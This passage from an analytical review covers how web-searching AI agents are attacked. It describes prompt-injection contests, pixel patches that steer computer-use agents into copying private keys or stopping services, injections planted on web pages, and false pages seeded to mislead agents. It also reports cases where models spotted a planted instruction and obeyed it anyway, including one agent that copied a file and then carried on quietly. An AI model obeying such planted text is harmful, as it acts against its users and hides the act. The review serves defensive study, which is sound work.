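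Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against a large Qwen model worked on Opus. An attacker who develops attacks that work on the hardest target therefore needs little extra effort to attack most of the others. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

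A model's general ability explained little about how often attacks on it succeeded. The researchers found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on those questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. This is consistent with what Rall and colleagues found for model size.

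The contest gave attackers some unrealistic advantages, since they could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over every attempt, including those by beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and an attacker with their skills could expect to beat the average. The researchers also switched off most models' reasoning. In a limited comparison on Kimi K2, reasoning lowered the success rate of replayed attacks from 35% to 30%.

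Gray Swan has kept the contest going with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to find attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Such tests should better reflect the risks users face, since a finished product has more defences than a model alone.

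### When the agent meets the planted text

Agents that search may read many results during one task, so an attacker's text can appear early or late. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether its position affects the attack's success. The experiments used 20 office scenarios, each designed to take three tool calls, and varied the position of the planted instructions from the first result to the fifth. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's target, such as an e-mail address, appeared in a tool call that would act on it.

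With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attacks in the first result succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. The count fell to four for the second result, two for the third, and none for the fourth and fifth. The first result accounted for 67% of the 18 successes. Rashidi suggests that developers could stop most attacks with little effort by cleaning only that result.

Attacks in later search results mostly failed because the agent never reached them, which weakens the advice. In 13 of the 20 trials with instructions in the second result, the agent finished its work before reading that result. When the agent did reach the instructions, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 trials at the first result, four of seven at the second and two of seven at the third. These samples are too small to show whether the agent became harder to fool. In a long research run, the agent would reach many later pages,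 and an attacker who knew that the developer cleaned only the first result would target the others.

All the results rest on small samples. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 78%. The rate varied between 25% and 75% with the style of the instructions, but none of the new styles differed significantly from the original. The effect of limiting the number of turns is also unclear. The success rate is stable according to the abstract, but a summary of the experiments lists 10% with a limit of three turns and 65% with five or seven.

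Rashidi repeated the position test with Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the 100 attacks succeeded. Haiku resisted some of them, but it never saw others because it tended not to call the tools.

### Pictures that carry instructions

An image that search adds to the model's context can contain text that the model reads, or a pattern of pixels that means nothing to people but pushes the model towards a particular output.

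In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) added written instructions to ordinary photographs and gave them to GPT-4-turbo, already an old model by then. The model received one photograph and nothing else. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's chosen text instead of describing the scene. When the words were large and brightly coloured, 12 different wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. Smaller text worked less well, and below a certain size it almost never worked. The researchers also blended the words into the background so that people would hardly notice them, and their best method still succeeded 64% of the time.

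That result shows that a photograph of a notice on a station door could carry instructions the office manager would overlook, but not that her agent would obey them. GPT-4-turbo had no competing request from a user and no tools to misuse, so the worst it could do was write the wrong text.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pixel patterns that target computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. They trained an image patch for each of five openly available models and placed the patches on web pages they controlled. The agents had harmless tasks, such as writing down information about the computer. The patch was meant to make them run a damaging command instead, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. The team followed each attack through to its consequences on isolated test machines.

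There were 15 harmful goals, two kinds of page and four harmless jobs, which made 120 cases for each model and 600 in total. Liu and colleagues measured success at three points:

| What had to happen | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output contained the attacker's command | 507 of 600 | 84.5% |
| The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action | 282 of 600 | 47.0% |
| The computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted | 122 of 600 | 20.3% |

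Attacks often failed partway because the agent formatted its output badly, clicked in the wrong place or returned to its original task. The model UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's command in every case but never caused the intended damage. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, 56% of attacks succeeded. In one of these, the agent copied the target file and then continued its original task, so the user might not have noticed anything.

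The patches also depended on their position. In a separate check, a patch worked in 11 of 12 tries at the position used in training, but failed in all 96 tries at nearby positions. The attacker also had to train each patch against the target model, which is practical for open models but much harder for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. These results are a serious warning for people who run open agents on their own computers. They are weaker evidence of a risk from pictures returned by OpenAI's or xAI's search tools, where the attacker controls neither the model nor the layout.

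### Why the published rates cannot be compared directly

The *AgentHijack*, GPT-4-turbo and Grok 4 figures aren't directly comparable because they don't all count the same event. *AgentHijack* gives two figures for the same 600 cases, 84.5% and 20.3%, depending on what is counted. Like the 84.5%, the 64% for GPT-4-turbo counts words that the model produced. The 72.4% for Grok 4 is more like the 20.3%, because Rall and colleagues counted only secrets that arrived at the attacker's server.

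The denominator matters just as much. The public contest produced three rates for every model, and they give very different impressions:

| Model | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Share of scenarios with at least one success | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% | 45% |

The share of attempts includes many weak attacks. The replayed attacks were much stronger, since all of them had succeeded at least once before. For a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker could get through, the share of scenarios is probably the most useful of the three measures, and by that measure even the best model looks vulnerable.

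Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 attempts, and planting text on a few hundred pages costs very little. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a model may resist every variation on one idea, so the formula gives only a rough sense of scale.

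Even rankings can change from one test to another. Grok 4 did worst by far in the test by Rall and colleagues. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their own attacks, it ranked among the more resistant models, close to OpenAI's and behind only Anthropic's. The tests used different tools, attacks and definitions of success, and xAI may have changed the model in between.

### What people actually plant on web pages

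Most planted instructions on the real web have more mundane purposes than those in the laboratory tests, which assume a capable attacker who wants to do harm. Khodayari and colleagues also grouped their roughly 15,300 instances, described earlier, by aim. The groups overlap because one instance can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
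| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site owners had placed 78% of the planted instructions. Comments and other user contributions accounted for only 1.4%, although that is the route in OpenAI's holiday example, where an agent finds harmful instructions in a review. Much of the material was copied, with 54 templates covering 95% of instances. It also stays online for a long time. Two-thirds of the archived copies of affected pages from a year earlier already contained planted instructions.

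About half the instances were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A search tool that passes only the page's text to the model would drop these, so an agent is likely to read fewer instances than were counted.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted text worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different examples of it. They supplied each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and checked every answer by hand. Small models followed the planted instructions in 8% of plain-text runs. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

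Across all models tested, models followed the planted instructions in 3.9% of runs when pages were supplied as plain text, and in 1.1% when they were supplied as HTML, the code that describes a page's structure. HTML often shows that a sentence is invisible to human readers, which may help the model recognise it as suspicious. Converting the page to plain text removes that information. However, whole HTML pages were too long for some models, and about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error.

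In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a scan for prompt injections on public web pages. It used monthly copies of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive. Each copy holds two to three billion pages. Google searched for common phrases from prompt injections, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place, and then had people check the results. The phrase search was not enough on its own because most matches came from articles that explain prompt injection.

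The instructions Google found in web pages included pranks, attempts to promote businesses, helpful notes for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained instructions to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of pages with planted instructions in the same week.

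The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest among attackers and expects attacks to increase in number and quality. An upward trend is plausible, but the report doesn't give the group's size. If the group was small, the increase may be only a handful of new sites copying the same text.

A random web page poses very little risk. In the part of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, and few of those instructions were meant to steal anything. But agents find pages through search, so an attacker who wants to reach people planning around a transit strike can write a page for that search.

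Both scans also searched for familiar phrases, so they were bound to find mostly crude attacks. A careful attacker would write instructions that fit the page and the agent's task, as contestants tried to do, and both scans would probably miss them. The scans also missed most social media and could not detect harmful text that a site shows only to AI agents. They are good evidence that crude attacks are common among planted instructions, but much weaker evidence that skilled attacks are rare.

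### Training models to resist

The providers' first response has been to train models to ignore planted instructions. In adversarial training, an automated attacker searches for instructions that fool the model, and the developer trains the model on those cases until it keeps to the user's task. The search then starts again for new weaknesses. The developer also has to check that the model still does legitimate work, because a model that ignored everything on a web page would be useless for search.

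According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, training with GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, raised resistance to indirect injection from 96.23% to 99.79% on an internal test. The failure rate therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%.

This is real progress, well above the 98% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5-Codex a year earlier, although the tests differ. But GPT-Red helped to produce both the training and the test. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, which better shows how the model handles new attacks. OpenAI mentions only GPT-Red in the card's description of the internal injection test, so it is hard to rule out Ye and colleagues' concern that defences memorise known attacks. By the rough formula above, a failure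 rate of 0.21% still gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 330 attempts.

OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests, one for connected services and one for search and function calling, because recent models' scores were too close to perfect to be informative. That is a little surprising for the second test. NeuralTrust, a security company, noted that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored a perfect 1.000 on connected services but only 0.910 on function calling in June 2026, so later scores on the second test must have risen sharply. The card no longer includes a separate score for search, the tool that brings in most of the text written by strangers.

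Attacks through tools have remained harder to stop than attacks typed into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) makes this point about results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in August. Users' agents spend much of their time reading tool results, so a company that quotes only its score for direct attacks would give those users too much confidence.

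Anthropic's models did best in the public contest, but in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. This is compatible with the contest figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.5, which is an average over single attempts, because a persistent attacker needs only one success in many. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the higher figure. VentureBeat also noted that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that tested it and to analyse results, which makes the evaluation less independent.

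Google's models improved too. Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which came too late for the main contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This probably overstates the improvement, because nobody had a chance to adapt the attacks to the newer model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough, and they call for systems that limit what an agent can do and keep outside text from influencing decisions about its actions.

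### Detecting planted instructions

A provider can also run a separate classifier that examines outside content before the main model acts on it. The classifier can block a suspicious page or remove part of it. When a new attack appears, a company can update a small classifier more quickly than it can retrain the main model.

According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Google described five layers of defense in June 2025: classifiers that detect injections, reminders to the model to stay on task, removal of suspicious web addresses, requests for the user's confirmation, and notices about attacks. Other readers were scornful, and one thought it laughable to try to block any but the most obvious malicious prompts.

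Willison objects to advertised detection rates even when a filter catches 99% of attacks. For data theft aimed at a particular company, he is probably right. His argument is weaker for the crude, copied instructions common on the real web. Attackers mostly don't adapt these to a particular agent, so a filter that caught 99% of them would spare users a lot of trouble. It would still be a mistake to connect a mailbox to an agent because of that figure.

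Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In the summarisation tests, closed commercial models pointed out planted instructions in about a quarter of runs, more often than any other group. Across all models, Khodayari and colleagues found six cases in which the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by warning about the page and then switching to the language the instruction specified. A separate classifier that can block content avoids this failure, because the main model doesn't have to decide whether to follow the instruction.

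Asking users to watch for attacks is a poor safeguard. Willison, quoted by VentureBeat on Anthropic's Cowork agent, thinks it is unfair to tell non-programmers to look out for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. The contest results support him, since the successful attacks generally left no sign in the final answer.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." Google expects to keep updating its defences because new kinds of content and more automated agents keep creating new openings for attack. Detection of this kind also works only when there is an instruction to detect. If a page about the strike simply gives the wrong time for the 8:10 train, an injection classifier won't flag it, because the page contains no instruction.

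## 2025 to 2026: false pages that contain no hidden instructions

An agent can mislead its user without being hijacked. If it copies a wrong train time from a web page, it is still doing what the user asked, and the page's author may have made an honest mistake.

An injection classifier has nothing to detect on such a page, and adversarial training doesn't help either, because the user has asked the agent to take facts from pages. Treating every search result purely as information would end prompt injection, but the model would still accept the wrong time from the page. To catch the error, the agent has to compare the page with others, check its date and consider who published it.

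### SafeSearch: one false page among real results

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, measured how often agents fail to do that. In one incident behind the study, a developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable page. This exposed his private key and cost him about $2,500. To check how often poor pages turn up in ordinary searches, the team also collected 8,933 top Google results for 1,000 plausible user questions. GPT-4.1 classified 4.3% of the results as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

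OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote the test cases. Each had a harmless question, a harmful result, a description of a web page that could cause that result, and a checklist for judging the agent's reply. The cases concerned events after the end of the models' training data, so that the models would depend on search. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then answered each question with and without the false page, and the team kept a case only if the harmful result appeared with the page and not without it. About 2,600 drafts yielded 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks.

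During a test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false page, and the team added it after five real Google results, but only in the agent's first search. Later searches returned only real pages, so the agent had a fair chance to discover the error.

The team tested 17 models, nine of them proprietary, in up to three kinds of agent. In the simplest, software searched for the user's exact question and gave the results to the model. In the second, the model could run up to three searches of its own choosing. The third, a deep-research agent, split the question into parts, reviewed what it had found and searched again if necessary. The team ran each case three times. The table shows how often two of the models failed in the simplest kind of agent.

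| Risk | The agent fails if it... | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | recommends the promoted product whatever its quality | 92.8% | 13.9% |
| Bias | repeats a claim that reinforces a stereotype | 86.1% | 16.7% |
| Harmful output | passes on dangerous content | 87.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt injection | includes something because the page told it to | 88.9% | 5.0% |
| Misinformation | repeats a false or unsupported claim | 96.7% | 35.6% |

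GPT-5 was about seven times as likely to repeat a false claim as to follow a planted instruction. OpenAI's work on prompt injection had evidently helped, but it helped much less against pages that contained false claims and no instructions.

The kind of agent also made a large difference to the overall rates:

| Model | Software runs one search | Model chooses its searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
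| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate the researchers highlighted, 4.6% when it chose its own searches. Without the false page, agents produced the harmful result in only 0.81% of runs on average, so the page caused nearly all the failures.

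More searching helps because the agent finds pages that contradict the false one, but agents often stop too early. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide how many searches to run, raising its limit from three to nine left its failure rate at about 74%. When it had to use every search, the rate was 50% with three searches and 37% with nine. Deep research also protected it far better against planted instructions, which it followed in 9.4% of runs, than against false claims, which it repeated in 77.2%.

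These rates describe how agents react once a false page has reached them, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use. The rates are higher because the test used only cases that had already fooled Qwen3-8B. Some questions also concern things that seem to be invented, such as a migraine drug called Neurozap, so real pages could hardly contradict the false one. On the other hand, the team didn't ask for persuasive pages in the main test, and the failure rate rose when they did. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and two people who checked 200 of its judgments each agreed with at least 96% of them.

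All the tested models date from 2025, and newer models have replaced the best known ones. OpenAI has moved from GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5 to the GPT-6 series, Google has replaced Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 also have successors. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, released four months apart, shows how quickly the numbers can fall, so the 90.5% is weak evidence about a current agent. The difference between kinds of risk may last longer, because developers have a clearer training target for planted instructions than for false claims.

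### Why a reminder did little

Dong and colleagues found that telling the model some search results may be unreliable was largely ineffective. They also had GPT-4.1-mini inspect each result separately and remove suspect ones before the agent saw them, which cut failures by roughly half. This filter caught 44.2% of the false pages, and it caught those mostly because nobody had tried to disguise them.

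GPT-4.1-mini could therefore recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it still used such pages when answering a question. The researchers call this a knowledge-action gap. A general reminder probably does little to close the gap because the model still has to identify the bad page while writing a helpful answer from the same material.

Summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning show the same pattern. When a summary discussed the sources' credibility, 15% of runs failed, compared with 35% when it didn't. But of the 645 runs whose summaries contained a specific warning about the false page, 123 (19%) still failed. Asking the model to reason more did not clearly improve the results.

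### How often public chatbots repeat false news

SafeSearch tested agents its researchers had assembled on pages they had commissioned. Audits of public chatbots are less controlled, but they test finished products on false claims already in circulation. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells the ratings, has run the longest series of these audits. It asks leading chatbots about false claims on controversial news topics and records whether they repeat the claim, correct it or refuse to answer.

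NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to a NewsGuard summary quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If the remaining answers were corrections, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, well short of doubling.

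Search may have contributed to both changes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that AI companies had given their chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer prompts, which made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread more falsehoods on others. The audit can't separate the effect of web access from that of fewer refusals, because it didn't run the same chatbots with search switched off.

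The rate has since come down somewhat. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and put the rate at more than 28% (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In May, NewsGuard (2026) reported 28.79%. This is probably the January result with more decimal places, because 95 false answers out of 330 gives 28.79%, and 330 was also the size of the audit that Talbot and Olson (2025) described in *AI False Claims Monitor*. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

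Ten claims is a small sample, and the comparisons between chatbots are even less reliable. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of answers and Gemini in 17%. With 30 answers per chatbot, the difference is only two answers, which could easily be chance. Perplexity's rise from zero to 46% is too large to dismiss as chance. NewsGuard also chooses controversial topics and claims that are already spreading, so its rates don't describe news answers in general.

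The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on more ordinary news questions. According to their full report, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% serious sourcing problems and 20% major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

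This is strong evidence that assistants were unreliable on news in 2025, across languages and countries, but weak evidence about false pages, since an assistant can invent a detail or attach the wrong link even when every page it read was accurate. The reviewers were well placed to spot mistakes in news coverage, but they worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers. According to the report, results had improved since an earlier BBC study, though the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

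Chatbots did better in a newer test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that all six corrected that premise, and that chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time overall.

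NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search results, counting a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the links, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the false story most of the time. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context. The objection about rarity is fair, and 30 questions in English can't settle a ranking. But NPR judged the links leniently. A search passed if even one relevant result didn't repeat the falsehood, so a user who clicked on another link could still have been misled.

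### When one new page changes the answer

NewsGuard's claims usually have many pages on both sides, but an agent has less to compare when only one page covers the question. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain described such a case in February 2026 in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He spent 20 minutes writing a post on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. Some answers noted that the post might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it wasn't, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

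The post contained no instruction to an AI system, and it was the only source on a subject nobody else had reason to write about. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with her own post and failed. Germain suggested in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his claim by then appeared on more pages, including his BBC article. That article called the claim a lie, so if he is right, even a correction can help a false claim outrank competing claims.

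Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested the same weakness more systematically on ten Chinese and English services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. They first collected 17,211 citations to see which sites the services rely on. On the service whose citations were most concentrated, 20 sites received 70.8% of them. They also found that 15 of 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites made it fairly easy for a newcomer to open an account and post.

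Next, the researchers published harmless posts about a concept they had made up, using distinctive names and numbers so they could recognise their material in an answer. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days. Where the posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. One article on a site that a service already favoured had more effect than 20 matched posts elsewhere, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Germain's personal site did much better, perhaps because it belonged to an established journalist.

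The team also paid a marketing company $14 to publicise a fabricated research topic. The company produced 13 posts, and one AI service cited its material within an hour. We can't tell from a single purchase how often such services succeed, but it shows that someone without technical skill can pay for an attempt. Liu and colleagues do not claim that they could change answers at will. No other pages covered their invented concept, whereas a false timetable would compete with the transit operator's own notice. A fake notice about a small local change, published before the operator had announced anything, would be closer to what they tested.

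Search companies can act on such pages before an agent sees them. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers in Search, PPC Land (2026) reported. Sites that break the rules, for example by mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings, may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land expects reliable detection to lag behind the policy, as it did with earlier kinds of spam. Because the policy is aimed at manipulation, it also doesn't cover honest pages that are out of date, such as one with an old timetable.

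### What search adds to accuracy

An agent without search would still be no better for the strike poster, because it would have to decline the task or guess the times. Search may also help the agent find a correction published after its training ended, and it gives the reader something to check.

Matthew DeVerna of Stanford and colleagues measured how much search helps AI models check facts. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, they asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Search helped more, but unevenly. OpenAI's models improved moderately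 and often cited PolitiFact itself, while Google's struggled to find useful pages.

The team then gave the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, and the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that access to the right information matters more than how well a model reasons about it. That is reasonable, but the summaries came from the same fact-checkers whose ratings the models had to predict, so the models were nearly given the answers. Most of the claims were also old enough for a published verdict to exist, which would not be the case for an agent searching for news on the morning of a strike.

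Dong and colleagues found the opposite risk in a smaller comparison. They asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with and without search. Search changed the answer in 46 cases, and in most of them the model became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often because of anecdotal blogs. The model was small, and the test can't show whether search helped or hurt overall because the team counted changed answers without scoring all 1,000 against medical evidence.

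Search is therefore most useful when good pages exist and the search tool finds them. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing a correction helps but isn't always enough. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after publishing its own articles on them, and several chatbots gave wrong answers both times.

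### Whether citations help

A citation lets a reader check whether an answer matches its source. NPR describes research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited pages. Most of those claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. The remaining claims had support but could still be false, because an agent that accurately repeats a false page and links to it passes this kind of check.

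The quality of the writing doesn't reveal the error either. In SafeSearch, an automated rater scored how useful each answer would seem to a user. Agents that chose their own searches averaged 92.2 out of 100 when the results included the false page and 91.4 when they didn't.

Sometimes a false story impersonates a trusted publication. In the July test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A reader could have discovered the problem by looking for the story on the magazine's own site.

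NewsGuard considers sourcing the main weakness of chatbots with web access, and says they increasingly rely on content farms and state propaganda. But DeVerna and colleagues found that nearly 99% of the sources their models cited were credible by NewsGuard's own ratings. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Searches for American political claims that PolitiFact has already checked find PolitiFact and large news organisations, whereas a search for a rumour from last week may find mainly the sites that started it.

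NewsGuard now sells a browser extension that shows its trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. This would help readers spot a state news agency with a long record of false reports. It would help much less with the platforms that Liu and colleagues studied. Thousands of strangers publish under the same web address on those platforms, so a site-wide score doesn't show whether one new post is true.

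## November 2025 to late 2026: image generators that search before they draw

So far in the strike poster example, the agent has searched the web with one tool and drawn the poster with another. From November 2025, Google and then OpenAI offered image generators that can also search. In search-grounded image generation, the system looks up facts or reference pictures on the web before it draws. The office manager can type one request for a poster with today's train times and receive the poster without seeing any search results. If the system relied on a false page, she may have to spot the error from the finished picture alone.

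### Google and OpenAI join the two tools

Google's *How to use Nano Banana Pro, like a Pro!*, published on 20 November 2025, presented an image model that could connect to Google Search. *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* suggests using the connection for recipes, weather and sport, and shows a pop-art weather graphic based on live search data. The model could combine up to 14 pictures and keep up to five people recognisable. Google called it the best model for legible text in pictures.

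Search was optional for developers. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani recommend it for pictures that need precise facts, such as biological diagrams and historical maps.

*Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro searched only for text, so it might find the name of a new building and still draw the wrong façade. Google added image search in Nano Banana 2. An example in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* asks the model to find accurate pictures of a quetzal, a Central American bird, before making a wallpaper of one. In the tutorial *Developer Guide*, a single call turns on both web and image search to illustrate a travel brochure. The tutorial then supplies a portrait photograph and has the model place that person in a real bamboo grove in Japan. Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, which also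 supports search.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says that its thinking mode adds reasoning and tools to image generation, so it can use live search results and make several pictures from one prompt. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had built reasoning into image generation. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that the model's knowledge ended in December 2025 and that thinking mode could plan the picture and add newer information from the web.

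The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reported that only paying customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans got thinking mode at launch. The mode could make up to eight pictures at once and keep characters, objects and style consistent across them. OpenAI suggested using this for comics, sets of social media graphics and designs for the rooms of a house. The manager could ask for a lobby poster, a slide for the screens by the lifts and a card for each floor. If the system made a mistake about the 8:10 train in its research, all the pictures could repeat it, and a colleague who saw the same time in two places might take the second as confirmation.

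Five days before Images 2.0, OpenAI added image generation to its coding agent, Codex. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) explains that the agent can create and revise pictures with gpt-image-1.5 and combine them with screenshots and code, for example to design a web page or a game. The same update added a built-in browser, more than 90 new plug-ins, and the ability to schedule work and resume it days or weeks later. An agent with all these features can take in a great deal of outside material before it draws anything. Its pictures may also go straight into widely used software, where an error could reach many people. Google had already let coding agents in its Antigravity platform draw mock-ups for the user to review in November 2025.

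OpenAI extended the next version, Images 2.5, to all ChatGPT and Codex users on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, with or without search. The company says the new version preserves the subjects of reference photographs better, which helps only when the reference is right. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for Images 2.6.

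### Gen-Searcher: training an agent to research a picture

The launch announcements don't explain how these products choose their searches or what they pass to the image model, but academic groups have built similar systems and published the steps.

*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) added agents based on GPT-4o to an existing image generator, OmniGen2. The system first drew a picture from the user's words alone. If the generator seemed to lack information about something in the request, the agents rewrote the prompt, fetched pictures from the web, or both, and then scored the new picture. They normally did this twice. On 100 prompts about memes, recent news and other niche subjects, a language model scored the pictures' accuracy at 86.8 out of 100, compared with 75.5 for OmniGen2 alone.

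Those agents followed written instructions. Feng and colleagues instead trained an agent, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model that reads text and images. Its `search` tool returned web addresses with short extracts, `image_search` returned pictures with brief descriptions, and `browse` returned a second model's summary of a page. After each result, the agent could use another tool or stop, which let it handle requests that take several steps. For example, to draw the winner of last week's race in the right kit, it would have to find out who won before looking for a photograph. When it stopped, it passed a rewritten prompt and a few reference pictures to a separate image generator.

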